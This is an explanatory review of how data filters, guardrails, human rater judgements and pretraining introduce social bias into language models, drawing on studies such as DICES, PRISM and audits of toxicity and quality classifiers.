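3. An existing multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, turned each text into a list of numbers. For each language, the team trained a small neural network to turn those numbers into a toxicity score.
4. They scored the web documents in nine languages (English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese) and removed the 5% with the highest scores in each.

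The last step removes 5% of the documents in each language, regardless of how many are toxic. If 1% of the German documents were toxic, even a perfect classifier would delete four harmless documents for every toxic one. If 10% of the Polish documents were toxic, half of the toxic ones would stay. The harmless documents ranked near the top are also unlikely to be a random selection, because they probably share vocabulary with abuse, as a victim's account of racist insults would. The classifier can also pick up the biases of the people who labelled its examples.

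The team exempted code, mathematics and two English collections that other developers had already selected for educational content. One of these collections supplied the English web text for the first training stage, so the toxicity classifier never checked that text. The team also applied toxicity and quality filters only to the 20 languages with the most data, because text in the others was too scarce to discard. The training data therefore kept both the abuse and the informal speech in about 1,790 languages, while the filters removed some of each from the other 20.

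### Quality classifiers

Toxicity filters are meant to remove harmful text, while quality classifiers estimate whether a document is worth learning from, usually by how closely it resembles text that a developer has chosen as good. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality classifier OpenAI had used for GPT-3. They trained it to distinguish 240 million words of good examples from the same amount of random Common Crawl text. The good examples came in equal parts from Wikipedia, a large collection of books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The classifier, a logistic regression, gives each word or short phrase a weight, adds up the weights in a document and converts the total into a probability that the document is "high quality".

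This procedure favors texts that resemble the good examples, without checking whether a text is true or well written. A fairly narrow set of people wrote those examples. In an open copy of the Reddit-linked collection, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC and the *Guardian* at the top.

Gururangan and colleagues used a quality filter to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, which let them compare similar writing from different places. Articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, were more likely to be rated high quality. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using words such as "I" or "you" lowered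 it by 5. The scores did not correspond to ratings of news sources' factual reliability, standardised test results or literary prizes.

The newspapers all used the same website template, so they were not a representative sample, and the demographic data describe neighbourhoods rather than individual writers. Still, the classifier's biases are what one would expect from how it was built. It also looks poorly suited to filtering data for a dialogue system. Conversation consists largely of short turns containing "I" and "you", so the filter would tend to discard the text that most resembles what users will type.

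The Apertus team used newer quality classifiers, which favour educational or "structured and knowledge-rich" text. In the 20 largest languages other than English, the quality filter removed the lowest-scoring 67% of documents for most of the training and the lowest-scoring 90% in a later stage, while the toxicity filter removed 5%. The quality filter therefore had far more opportunity to remove a group's way of writing from the corpus.

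### Queer slang

*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) compares how two toxicity classifiers handle 3,405 harmless English sentences containing more than 500 queer slang terms. The sentences were taken from Reddit, podcasts and film subtitles, and 33 volunteers checked a sample. A classifier from the pipeline for Dolma, an open corpus, wrongly marked 7.81% of the sentences as toxic, while a version of HateBERT wrongly marked 31.16%. Reclaimed slurs scored highest, but harmless expressions such as "throw shade", meaning to insult someone subtly, could score just as high. Much of this vocabulary comes from Black and Latin American drag communities.

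This seems to make toxicity filters the obvious suspect when a model handles queer slang badly. Veloso and colleagues tested that idea on a one-billion-parameter model trained on Dolma. They measured how well it predicted the sentences in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −ln(probability of the text) ÷ (number of bytes × ln 2)

A lower figure means better prediction. For every slang term with at least ten sentences, Veloso and colleagues compared this figure with the scores from Dolma's filters. Toxicity scores did not correlate significantly with it, but quality scores did. The model was worse at predicting slang in sentences that the quality filter rated low. They conclude that quality filters might be the cause and ask for more research.

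The evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not check which sentences were missing from Dolma. Even if the filter had removed nothing, unusual, informal sentences might receive low quality scores and be hard to predict for the same reason. Still, the result fits the proportions in the Apertus pipeline and suggests that replacing a crude toxicity filter may fix only the smaller problem.

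Keeping more slang does not necessarily make a model less biased. Veloso and colleagues compared models trained on 25 different corpora and found that models that predicted queer slang better tended to do worse on WinoQueer, a test for anti-queer stereotypes, though the correlation was weak (−0.34) and not statistically significant. This is possibly because much web text containing queer slang is hostile or written by outsiders. When they trained a model further on part of their own collection of sentences, it predicted the rest better and its overall bias score improved, although they chose the best of five training settings.

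### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

Dialogue systems often have a second layer of screening called a guardrail, a classifier that checks users' messages and the system's answers while the system is running. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues audited four pretraining filters and three guardrails on the same text to find out whether both layers remove mentions of the same people.

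The study used sentences from 102,727 English documents in a 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. Each sentence mentioned a gender or a region of origin, either directly or by naming a person listed in the database Wikidata. Two of the four filters are word lists. Hatebase contains slurs, and the other, labeled Shutterstock in the study, is the list of sexual words used for C4. The remaining two filters are the Dolma toxicity classifier and an earlier version of HateBERT. The three guardrails are Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which comes from the developers of the safety test SALAD-Bench. Each guardrail received the sentences as if a user had typed them.

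| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged | Central American mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase (filter) | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Shutterstock (filter) | 48.5% | 76.8% | 99.3% |
| Dolma (filter) | 23.0% | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT (filter) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 65.9% |
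| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 98.7% |

All three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people much more often than mentions of cisgender people, and women more often than men. Of the four filters, only the list of sexual words showed the same pattern, for transgender and Central American mentions. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups, but their figures do not support this for the other three filters.

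The percentages also do not measure a group's overall risk of removal because, according to the description of the method, they cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged. Suppose 1,000 sentences mention one group, and the blocklist flags 10 of them while the other filters flag none. The blocklist's rate is then 100%. If 1,000 sentences mention a second group, and the blocklist flags 50 while a toxicity classifier flags a different 50, the blocklist's rate is 50%, although the second group loses ten times as many sentences. The printed figures do not quite match the description. If every counted sentence had triggered at least one filter, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77%.

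The Central American result needs particular care because the regional analysis had only 9,975 sentences for seventeen regions and included any region with at least 50. Three systems flagged more than 95% of the Central American sentences, so those sentences may well resemble each other, perhaps because many come from a few pornographic sites. Pornography could also explain part of the difference in flagging between transgender and cisgender mentions. The published rates do not separate sexual from non-sexual sentences, so they do not show how much of the flagging was mistaken.

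Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by filters and 91.3% of those flagged by guardrails. For example, the Dolma classifier had flagged a sentence describing how doctors scrape a wart to examine it, but one student wanted to keep it because people with warts would otherwise lose health information.

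The students gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, which sounds better than it is. Because both usually chose to keep a sentence, they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa was 0.46, which is usually considered moderate agreement. Given the observed agreement of 85%, this implies a chance agreement of about 72%. The written reasons also conflicted. Advertisements for sex work were listed both as sentences to remove, because they treat women as goods, and as sentences to keep, because removing them would make sex workers invisible.

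The sample deliberately included a large share of sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. It therefore under-represented obvious abuse that every system recognises, so the 88.5% figure probably overstates how often filters are wrong in ordinary use. Stranisci and colleagues describe the annotation as a first pass, enough to show the direction of the disagreement but not how it varies between cultures. A larger group of annotators, including transgender and Central American people, might classify some of the sentences differently.

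The two layers of screening also target different content. Of 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, the guardrails classified 1.5% to 4.2% as unsafe. About two thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for privacy or intellectual property, which none of the four filters was designed to detect. However, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed with the sexual-word list about as well as the two students agreed with each other (kappa of about 0.5). A transgender user could therefore be affected both by a system that has learned less from text about people like them and by a guardrail that is more likely to block their message.

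### The case for filtering

The case for removing toxic text is that models learn from it. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) tested this directly in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*. Such tests are impractical for most researchers because every change to the corpus requires training a new model from scratch. They used a small model from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has encountered. One training run took about 30 hours of GPU time, compared with more than 500 for BERT, a standard language model from 2018.

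Classifiers marked 3.39% of the sentences in the corpus as toxic or hateful. Trhlik and colleagues trained one model without these sentences and another without an equal number of harmless ones. Both models did slightly worse on language tasks. Removing the toxic sentences considerably reduced bias, measured as the average of the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores, and removing harmless ones did not produce as large a drop. The reduction therefore came from the content of the removed sentences and not just from the smaller corpus.

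Trhlik and colleagues also tried to remove the abuse from toxic sentences while keeping the information. They had a larger model, Llama 3.3, rewrite the sentences politely, and discarded the few it could not clean up. Performance improved slightly, but bias fell surprisingly little. They suspect that the rewriting introduced the larger model's biases. Some stereotypes may also have survived the polite rewording.

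Adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word worked better than rewriting the text. The copies made the corpus about 59% larger, and the resulting model was clearly less biased and nearly as capable after enough training. Duplicating random sentences instead reduced bias only a little. Adding swapped copies takes more computing time, but it does not delete anyone's writing.

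The toxicity result is good evidence that filtering can reduce bias, although it comes from a small model that fills in missing words and does not converse. The filter also seems to have been unusually accurate. Trhlik and colleagues read 200 of the sentences it marked and judged the vast majority to be toxic. A web filter with many more false alarms might reduce bias less, and the effect can also depend on the corpus.

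The argument for quality filters is that they improve performance, and it may weaken as models grow. Mohri and colleagues trained models of different sizes on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest models did better with filtered text, but models with about 330 million parameters or more did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the filtered versions if they were trained long enough. Larger models could even benefit from extra documents whose words were in random order. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has enough capacity to process bad text separately, so that it does not interfere with the rest.

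Filtering still makes sense for current models. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat training on a filtered version only at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times the computation in the largest training runs they know of. Their small sample also put the strictest filter at a disadvantage, because it left only about 14 million tokens, which the model read repeatedly. They measured how well the models predicted text and did not measure bias. If the estimate is right, though, developers with enough computing power will no longer be able to cite performance as a reason to delete dialect and conversation.

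The same argument does not extend to toxic text, because a model could get better at both predicting web text and producing insults. Some researchers still favour keeping some toxic text. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, who argue that a model pretrained on toxic text represents toxicity more clearly, which makes toxic behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

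## Whose judgements train the system

People usually supply the labels that toxicity classifiers learn from, and post-training needs many more human judgements. A rater may spend a minute or two on each judgement, but the system will apply what it learned from those judgements in every later conversation.

### What raters do

Raters contribute to a dialogue system in four ways. Some label texts as toxic or harmless for filters and guardrails. Others read conversations with a chatbot and judge whether its replies are safe, which helps developers test and fine-tune the system. Some write example answers for the model to imitate. Others choose among several answers to the same question, and developers use these preferences to train a reward model.

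The pool of raters can be small. HH, a preference dataset Anthropic released in 2022, contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, or about 1,470 each on average. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that all of the data is in English, that only one person rated each prompt, and that the published version does not separate one rater's choices from another's. Most of what researchers know about raters comes from published datasets like this one, and the pools behind commercial assistants may differ.

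Instructions for raters can be very detailed. For DICES, a collection of safety ratings, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*) asked raters about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater.

Most annotation projects collect only three to five ratings per conversation. When the ratings differ, developers typically take a majority vote, as Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*.

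### How a majority vote erases a minority

Suppose a company asks 100 people to judge a reply in which a chatbot jokingly imitates the user's dialect. Twenty of them speak the dialect and 80 do not. Eighteen of the speakers (90%) and 16 of the non-speakers (20%) rate the reply unsafe.

| Method | Share calling the reply unsafe | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34% | Safe |
| Both groups weighted equally | 55% | Unsafe |
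| Distribution kept | 20% of non-speakers, 90% of speakers | None yet |

If the raters judge 50 such replies in the same way, the speakers are outvoted on all 50. A classifier trained on the merged labels then learns to label these jokes as safe, although nine in ten of the speakers they imitate objected to every one.

Hiring more raters from the same population does not help. If the company picked five people at random from a large pool with these proportions, a majority would call the reply unsafe about 22% of the time. With 1,000 people, a majority would almost never do so.

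Weighting the groups equally means averaging 20% and 90%, which gives 55%. Each speaker's vote then counts four times as much as a non-speaker's. This can overturn a clear majority. If 70% of non-speakers and 10% of speakers objected to another reply, an ordinary vote would label it unsafe, with 58% objecting, but equal weighting would lower that figure to 40%. Someone also has to decide which groups get a weight of their own, and a group with only a few raters can swing the result by chance.

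The company could instead keep the distribution and train a model to predict how many people will object. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement between annotators, finds that research is moving in this direction. The model would need to predict a separate figure for each group, because the overall figure of 34% would look the same if a third of each group had objected. Even then, the company would need a rule for when to block a reply, such as whenever more than half of any group objects. But it could choose that rule openly and change it later without paying for new ratings.

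### Dialect and hate-speech labels

The classic evidence that labels can carry bias into software predates today's assistants. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for abuse, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. In both, tweets that resembled African American English were more likely to be labelled, for example, "offensive" or "abusive".

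Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The other classifier wrongly flagged 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive.

Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem, because the first classifier correctly labelled 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and only 87.5% of those in white-aligned English. The builders of the smaller collection had searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, the list of slurs that also serves as a pretraining filter, and crowdworkers had labelled more than three quarters of the results offensive. When most tweets are labelled offensive, a classifier that applies that label too often to one dialect will still usually be right.

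These error rates are measured against the crowdworkers' labels, so they do not capture mistakes in those labels. To test the raters, Sap and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text. A second also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third read instructions to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the first group's answers were that the tweet could offend someone, compared with 33.1% in the second group and 30.1% in the third.

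Part of the bias therefore seems to come from showing raters a sentence without information about its speaker, which developers can change. The size of the effect is less certain, because three quarters of the raters were white and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The dialect labels also came from the same statistical model of tweets and census data as the dialect figures for C4.

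### One reply, 104 raters

Groups of raters are hard to compare with five ratings per text, so Aroyo and colleagues collected far more. They used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For the more balanced of their two sets, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 included 21 to 25 people from each of four groups (Asian, Black, Latino and white) and 13 multiracial people.

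In one conversation, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 61 of the 104 raters called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest were unsure. Of the Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the white raters. With only the 25 white raters, a majority vote would not have labelled the reply unsafe.

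Homan and colleagues analysed both DICES datasets, with 252 raters from the United States and India and 1,340 conversations. They used multilevel models to estimate how strict each rater tends to be, how unsafe each conversation generally seems, and what group membership adds. Raters' backgrounds helped to predict their ratings, often through combinations of characteristics, such as race and gender, which together mattered particularly for South Asian and East Asian women. Some of the groups were tiny, and the results for Indigenous raters are based on only ten people.

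Google's in-house safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of the raters on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe, while the reverse happened in 4%. The experts write the guidelines for raters, so they may apply them more strictly. Still, a company that replaced its experts with a majority vote of diverse raters would have ended up with a more permissive system, which it may not have expected.

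### Who chooses, and from what

DICES measures safety, but much of post-training depends on which answers people like. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and recorded 8,011 of their conversations with 21 language models. Participants picked their own topics, received up to four answers to their opening message, and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no definition of a good answer. The sample was less global than the number of countries suggests, since every participant spoke English and worked through the crowdwork site Prolific, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

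The models' ranking depended on who was asked. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, and one of the Mistral models rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this variation could be chance, since samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated a small panel choosing one model for everyone. They repeatedly drew 100 people from the American sample, found the model those people rated highest, and checked how the rest of the sample had rated it. All-white panels did slightly better than representative panels for the population as a whole, but worse for non-white people. Average satisfaction can therefore rise while a minority gets a worse assistant. Even the most popular model was the Americans' first choice only 45% of the time when it was among the answers they saw.

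Even a perfectly representative panel of raters can choose only from the answers it is shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, the raters' choices won't show which of them would have preferred a religious one.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose among a Llama model's default answer and three prepared answers. Two of the prepared answers reflected opposite ends of a scale of values, and the third was balanced. The main scales came from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from "survival" values, which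 stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy.

People in every country varied widely on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. But the English answers of 21 language models lay almost entirely at the secular and self-expression ends, a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. In 60% to 80% of cases, four answers from the same model included no traditional answer, or no survival-oriented one. The 41% figure is rough because another model scored the answers and the main analysis excluded people's choices of the default Llama answer.

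Zhang and colleagues got more varied answers by asking one model to write four at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. In a training experiment, models fine-tuned on these varied sets took on whichever values the training data favoured, while models fine-tuned on ordinary sets barely changed from their default values. A language model stood in for the human raters, so the experiment shows that a system can learn such preferences, but not that users would be happier with that system.

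Zhang and colleagues then used varied answer sets to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education, compared with the £9 that Kirk and colleagues had paid.

### Culture in safety ratings

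Most safety datasets cannot show whether culture matters, because their makers did not record it. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, went through 1,062 candidate records and found only eight datasets with both demographic and geographic information about the raters. DICES and PRISM were among them. Saakyan and colleagues grouped countries into cultural zones using Inglehart and Welzel's scales and fitted models of this form:

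rating = overall average + effect of the rater's groups + rater's own tendency + item's own severity + leftover noise

Adding the cultural zone improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets, even after accounting for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. The improvement was small, since culture explained an average of 4.6% of the remaining differences between raters. One dataset, on stereotypes in AI-generated images, raises this average with a figure of 18.5%. Raters from each culture judged different images in that dataset, so it is hard to separate the effect of culture from the effect of the images. Without that dataset, the average is about 2.7%.

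A small average effect can still matter for particular items. In one dataset, a comment beginning "Disgusting!" asked how many more decades the Catholic Church would take to "wise up". None of the eight raters from secular, self-expression countries found it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expression countries did. Under a majority vote among those thirteen, the comment would have counted as inoffensive.

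Saakyan and colleagues estimate that, in most of the datasets, roughly 10% of items are judged unsafe by exactly one of four such cultural groups. This is probably closer to an upper limit, because they accepted groups with as few as three raters and, on some scales, counted any rating above "completely safe" as unsafe. A stricter cut-off reduced the figure to about 3%.

### Why raters disagree

Researchers dispute how much of this disagreement demographics can explain. DICES and the work on culture show that groups differ on average. But Xu and Jurgens cite a 2024 study by Davani and colleagues in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture did. They also cite a 2023 study by Orlikowski and colleagues in which adding demographic data to a model of annotators did little to improve it. Xu and Jurgens warn against assuming that an individual will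 judge as their group does on average.

Both sides can be right. The gap between Black and white raters on the lynching reply was large, but about three in ten Black raters did not call it unsafe. In the eight datasets with cultural information, demographics on their own accounted for only about 5% of the differences between raters. A company can easily ask about group membership, so it is a reasonable basis for deciding whom to recruit, but it predicts one person's answer poorly.

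Some disagreement between annotators has nothing to do with values. Xu and Jurgens report a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time. Oesterling and colleagues separate mistakes of this kind from unclear instructions and from real differences in values, because each needs a different response. Better training and checks can reduce mistakes. Unclear instructions, such as a policy that bans "offensive language" without mentioning quotations in a history lesson, should be rewritten. Differences in values call for a discussion about whose view should count. To tell the three causes apart, Oesterling and colleagues fit simple rules, such as "a text is unsafe if it mentions certain topics", to each annotator's past labels and compare the rules between people. The causes can be hard to separate, since rewriting an unclear policy often means choosing between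 values.

Raters' working conditions may also bias their judgements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or exhaustion may change which answers raters prefer. Suppose rested raters choose a soothing answer over a more accurate one 50% of the time, and exhausted raters 70%. If half of the labels come from exhausted raters, the soothing answer wins 60% of the comparisons, and collecting more labels in the same proportions would not change that. The raters might still agree with each other, so the usual checks on agreement would not reveal the problem.

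Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and do not claim to have found the effect. Most public evidence of strain among such workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less about people who compare ordinary answers. Preference datasets rarely record workload, breaks or what a rater had read beforehand, which makes it hard to check them for the effect.

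### When the raters are psychiatrists

Disagreement between raters may not be limited to untrained crowdworkers. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four language models had given to invented messages about mental health. After practising together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

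The raters agreed poorly on every quality they scored. Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. The raters' scores differed most for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least for answers about ADHD.

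The psychiatrists agreed least on whether an answer made the limits of an AI system clear. One gave 92% of the answers a 2, and explained in interviews that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that this one gave a 4. Averaging the two scores gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's standard.

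The interviews revealed two clear and defensible standards behind the 4s and 2s, so more training could make the scores agree only if one psychiatrist gave up a professional opinion. Neither the sample of three, which is too small to represent a profession, nor similar quality among the answers, which can lower correlations by leaving little real variation to agree on, explains this disagreement away.

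### What developers can do

Developers should recruit raters from the groups that will use the system or appear in its answers. Saakyan and colleagues recommend balancing raters by cultural background as well as age, gender and ethnicity. If raters have not described their own culture, the country where they were born or have lived longest is a better guide than the country where they live now, because they may have moved recently. Several people from each group need to rate the same items so that developers can distinguish differences between groups from differences between items.

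It is just as important to keep each rating separate, with a code for the rater, the exact wording of the instructions and the answers the rater rejected. Community Alignment includes written reasons for 44% of its comparisons and at least ten raters for each of 2,582 prompts. Recording raters' working hours and breaks would allow a test of the stress hypothesis. *PRISM-X* (2026) reused PRISM two years later to study models adapted to individual users, which would have been impossible if Kirk and colleagues had published only averages. However, a detailed profile can make a rater easier to identify, so raters should be able to leave questions about their background unanswered.

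Language models are not yet a dependable substitute for a varied pool of people. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict groups' responses to survey questions and similar tasks. On a scale where 0 means predicting that all options are equally popular and 100 means a perfect prediction, the best model scored 40.8. Post-training improved predictions on questions where most people agreed but worsened them where people were divided, which is where a developer would need the help. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better. Saakyan and colleagues (2026) tested only small models, and none could reliably predict the safety judgements of all four cultural groups. Fine-tuned models were somewhat better at finding items on which the groups would split, so developers could use them to decide which items to send to more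 people.

Recruiting a diverse pool of annotators doesn't determine how to combine their answers, and that choice can reverse a label, as in the dialect example. It also doesn't determine which values should prevail when people understand each other and still disagree, which is one reason some developers have asked the public to help choose the principles themselves. For example, a panel of 300 psychiatrists would give a developer a good estimate of how many psychiatrists want a chatbot to remind users that it is an AI, but the developer would still have to decide whether the chatbot should do so.

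## How pretraining and post-training shape bias

A dialogue system's language model processes trillions of tokens of text before it learns anything from raters. Several recent studies suggest that the model picks up most of its stereotypes during this pretraining and keeps them through later training. The evidence for this early learning is fairly good, but it does not fully support some researchers' conclusion that developers have to change pretraining to remove bias.

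### Why predicting the next word teaches stereotypes

During pretraining, the software compares the model's prediction of each token with the token that a person actually wrote. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gives the standard training objective, the average next-token cross-entropy. In simplified notation:

loss = −(1/n) × [ln P(token 1) + ln P(token 2) + … + ln P(token n)]

Each P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, given everything before it. The loss is high when these probabilities are low, and training adjusts the parameters to lower it.

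Suppose that in the training text "The nurse said that" continues with "she" 70% of the time and with "he" 30% of the time. If the model gives "she" a probability of p and "he" the rest, its average loss on that word is:

−0.7 × ln p − 0.3 × ln(1 − p)

The loss is 0.69 if p is 50%, 0.61 if p is 70% and 0.76 if p is 90%. It is lowest at exactly 70%, so training pushes the model away from an even split and towards the proportions in the corpus. Learning any regularity in the corpus lowers the loss in the same way, whether it is that nurses work in hospitals or that nurses are women.

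To measure how strongly a corpus links two words, researchers often use pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often the words occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) ÷ (P(u) × P(v))]

Yahia and colleagues used this measure on the training data of two model families, and counted two words as occurring together if they were within 40 words of each other. One of their example pairs describes Italy as full of "lazy" people in one version and "diligent" people in the other. Suppose a corpus of a million words contains "Italy" 1,000 times, "lazy" 200 times and "diligent" 100 times, and that "lazy" turns up near "Italy" 32 times and "diligent" 8 times. Then:

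PMI(Italy, lazy) = log₂ [32 × 1,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 200)] = log₂ 160 ≈ 7.3

PMI(Italy, diligent) = log₂ [8 × 1,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 100)] = log₂ 80 ≈ 6.3

The raw counts differ by a factor of four, but "lazy" is also twice as common overall. The difference of 1 in PMI means that, after allowing for this, the corpus links "Italy" with "lazy" twice as strongly as with "diligent". (Both values are far above zero because a window of 40 words on each side gives even unrelated words about 80 chances to meet. This cancels out in the difference.)

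None of those 32 passages has to claim that Italians are lazy. A joke, a complaint about a hotel or an article attacking the stereotype would put the words equally close together. PMI is also only a rough guide to what a neural network learns, because the network can use word order and context.

### When the bias appears

Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints, or saved snapshots of models in training. Most came from OLMo 2 and from Pythia, another open family of models. For the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the stereotype score on the revised CrowS-Pairs sentences developed as follows:

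| Point in training | Stereotype score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% |
| Step 10,000 (0.5% of pretraining) | 54.9% |
| Step 130,000 (6.8% of pretraining) | 58.1% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% |
| End of mid-training | 59.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 59.1% |
| After preference optimisation | 59.9% |
| Finished assistant | 59.7% |

Yahia and colleagues conclude that the model acquired its bias within the first 130,000 steps, or about 7% of pretraining. Much of it seems to have come sooner, since in their figures almost two thirds of the total rise in the bias score took place in the first 10,000 steps. Part of that early rise may only reflect the fading of the sentence-length effect that pulls an untrained model's score below 50%, but half of the rise above 50% had also happened by step 10,000. The changes after step 130,000 are small enough to be chance, because a score based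 on 1,677 pairs has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points.

The overall score does not show the large differences between groups. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 75% on disability and 71% on socioeconomic status, but 43% on religion. The disability score is based on only 65 pairs.

The bias rose along with general ability during pretraining. The stereotype score had a correlation of 0.90 with how well the model predicted the last word of a story passage. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two quantities that climb quickly and then level off will correlate strongly.

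The comparison with word co-occurrence is more informative. For each sentence pair, Yahia and colleagues calculated how much more strongly the corpus linked the group with the stereotyped word than with its opposite. They then checked whether the model favoured the stereotype more in pairs where this link was stronger, after controlling for word frequency and sentence length. This relationship was absent before training but significant from step 2,000 onwards, in both model families and on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Post-training largely left it in place. This is what one would expect if the model learned stereotypes the same way it learned other patterns in how words occur together. However, the result is a correlation, and a firmer test is to change the training data and measure how the model's bias changes.

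### Changing the seed or the data

Some variation between models comes from the random seed, which determines a model's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the training text. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters that differed only in their seeds. Overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, but scores for physical appearance ranged from 46% to 65%. That category has 72 pairs, so the highest and lowest scores differ by 14 pairs.

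Training several models with different random seeds and keeping the least biased one is unlikely to work well. The seed that scored closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs did not score closest on StereoSet, and the ranking of the seeds changed during training.

The choice of data made more difference. Yahia and colleagues tested 25 models with a billion parameters each, trained with the same settings on different mixtures of text. CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.7% and StereoSet scores from 59.4% to 63.7%. The results for two web corpora illustrate how hard it is to predict the effect of a quality filter:

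| Training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon+CC | 56.1% | 61.7% |
| Falcon+CC, top 10% by quality | 59.7% | 63.7% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% by quality | 57.3% | 62.9% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 3% by educational value | 52.0% | 60.0% |

The same kind of quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score for one corpus and lowered it for the other. The strict educational filter lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by seven points, the largest improvement in the set, but lowered the StereoSet score by only two. Like other quality filters, it may also remove informal writing.

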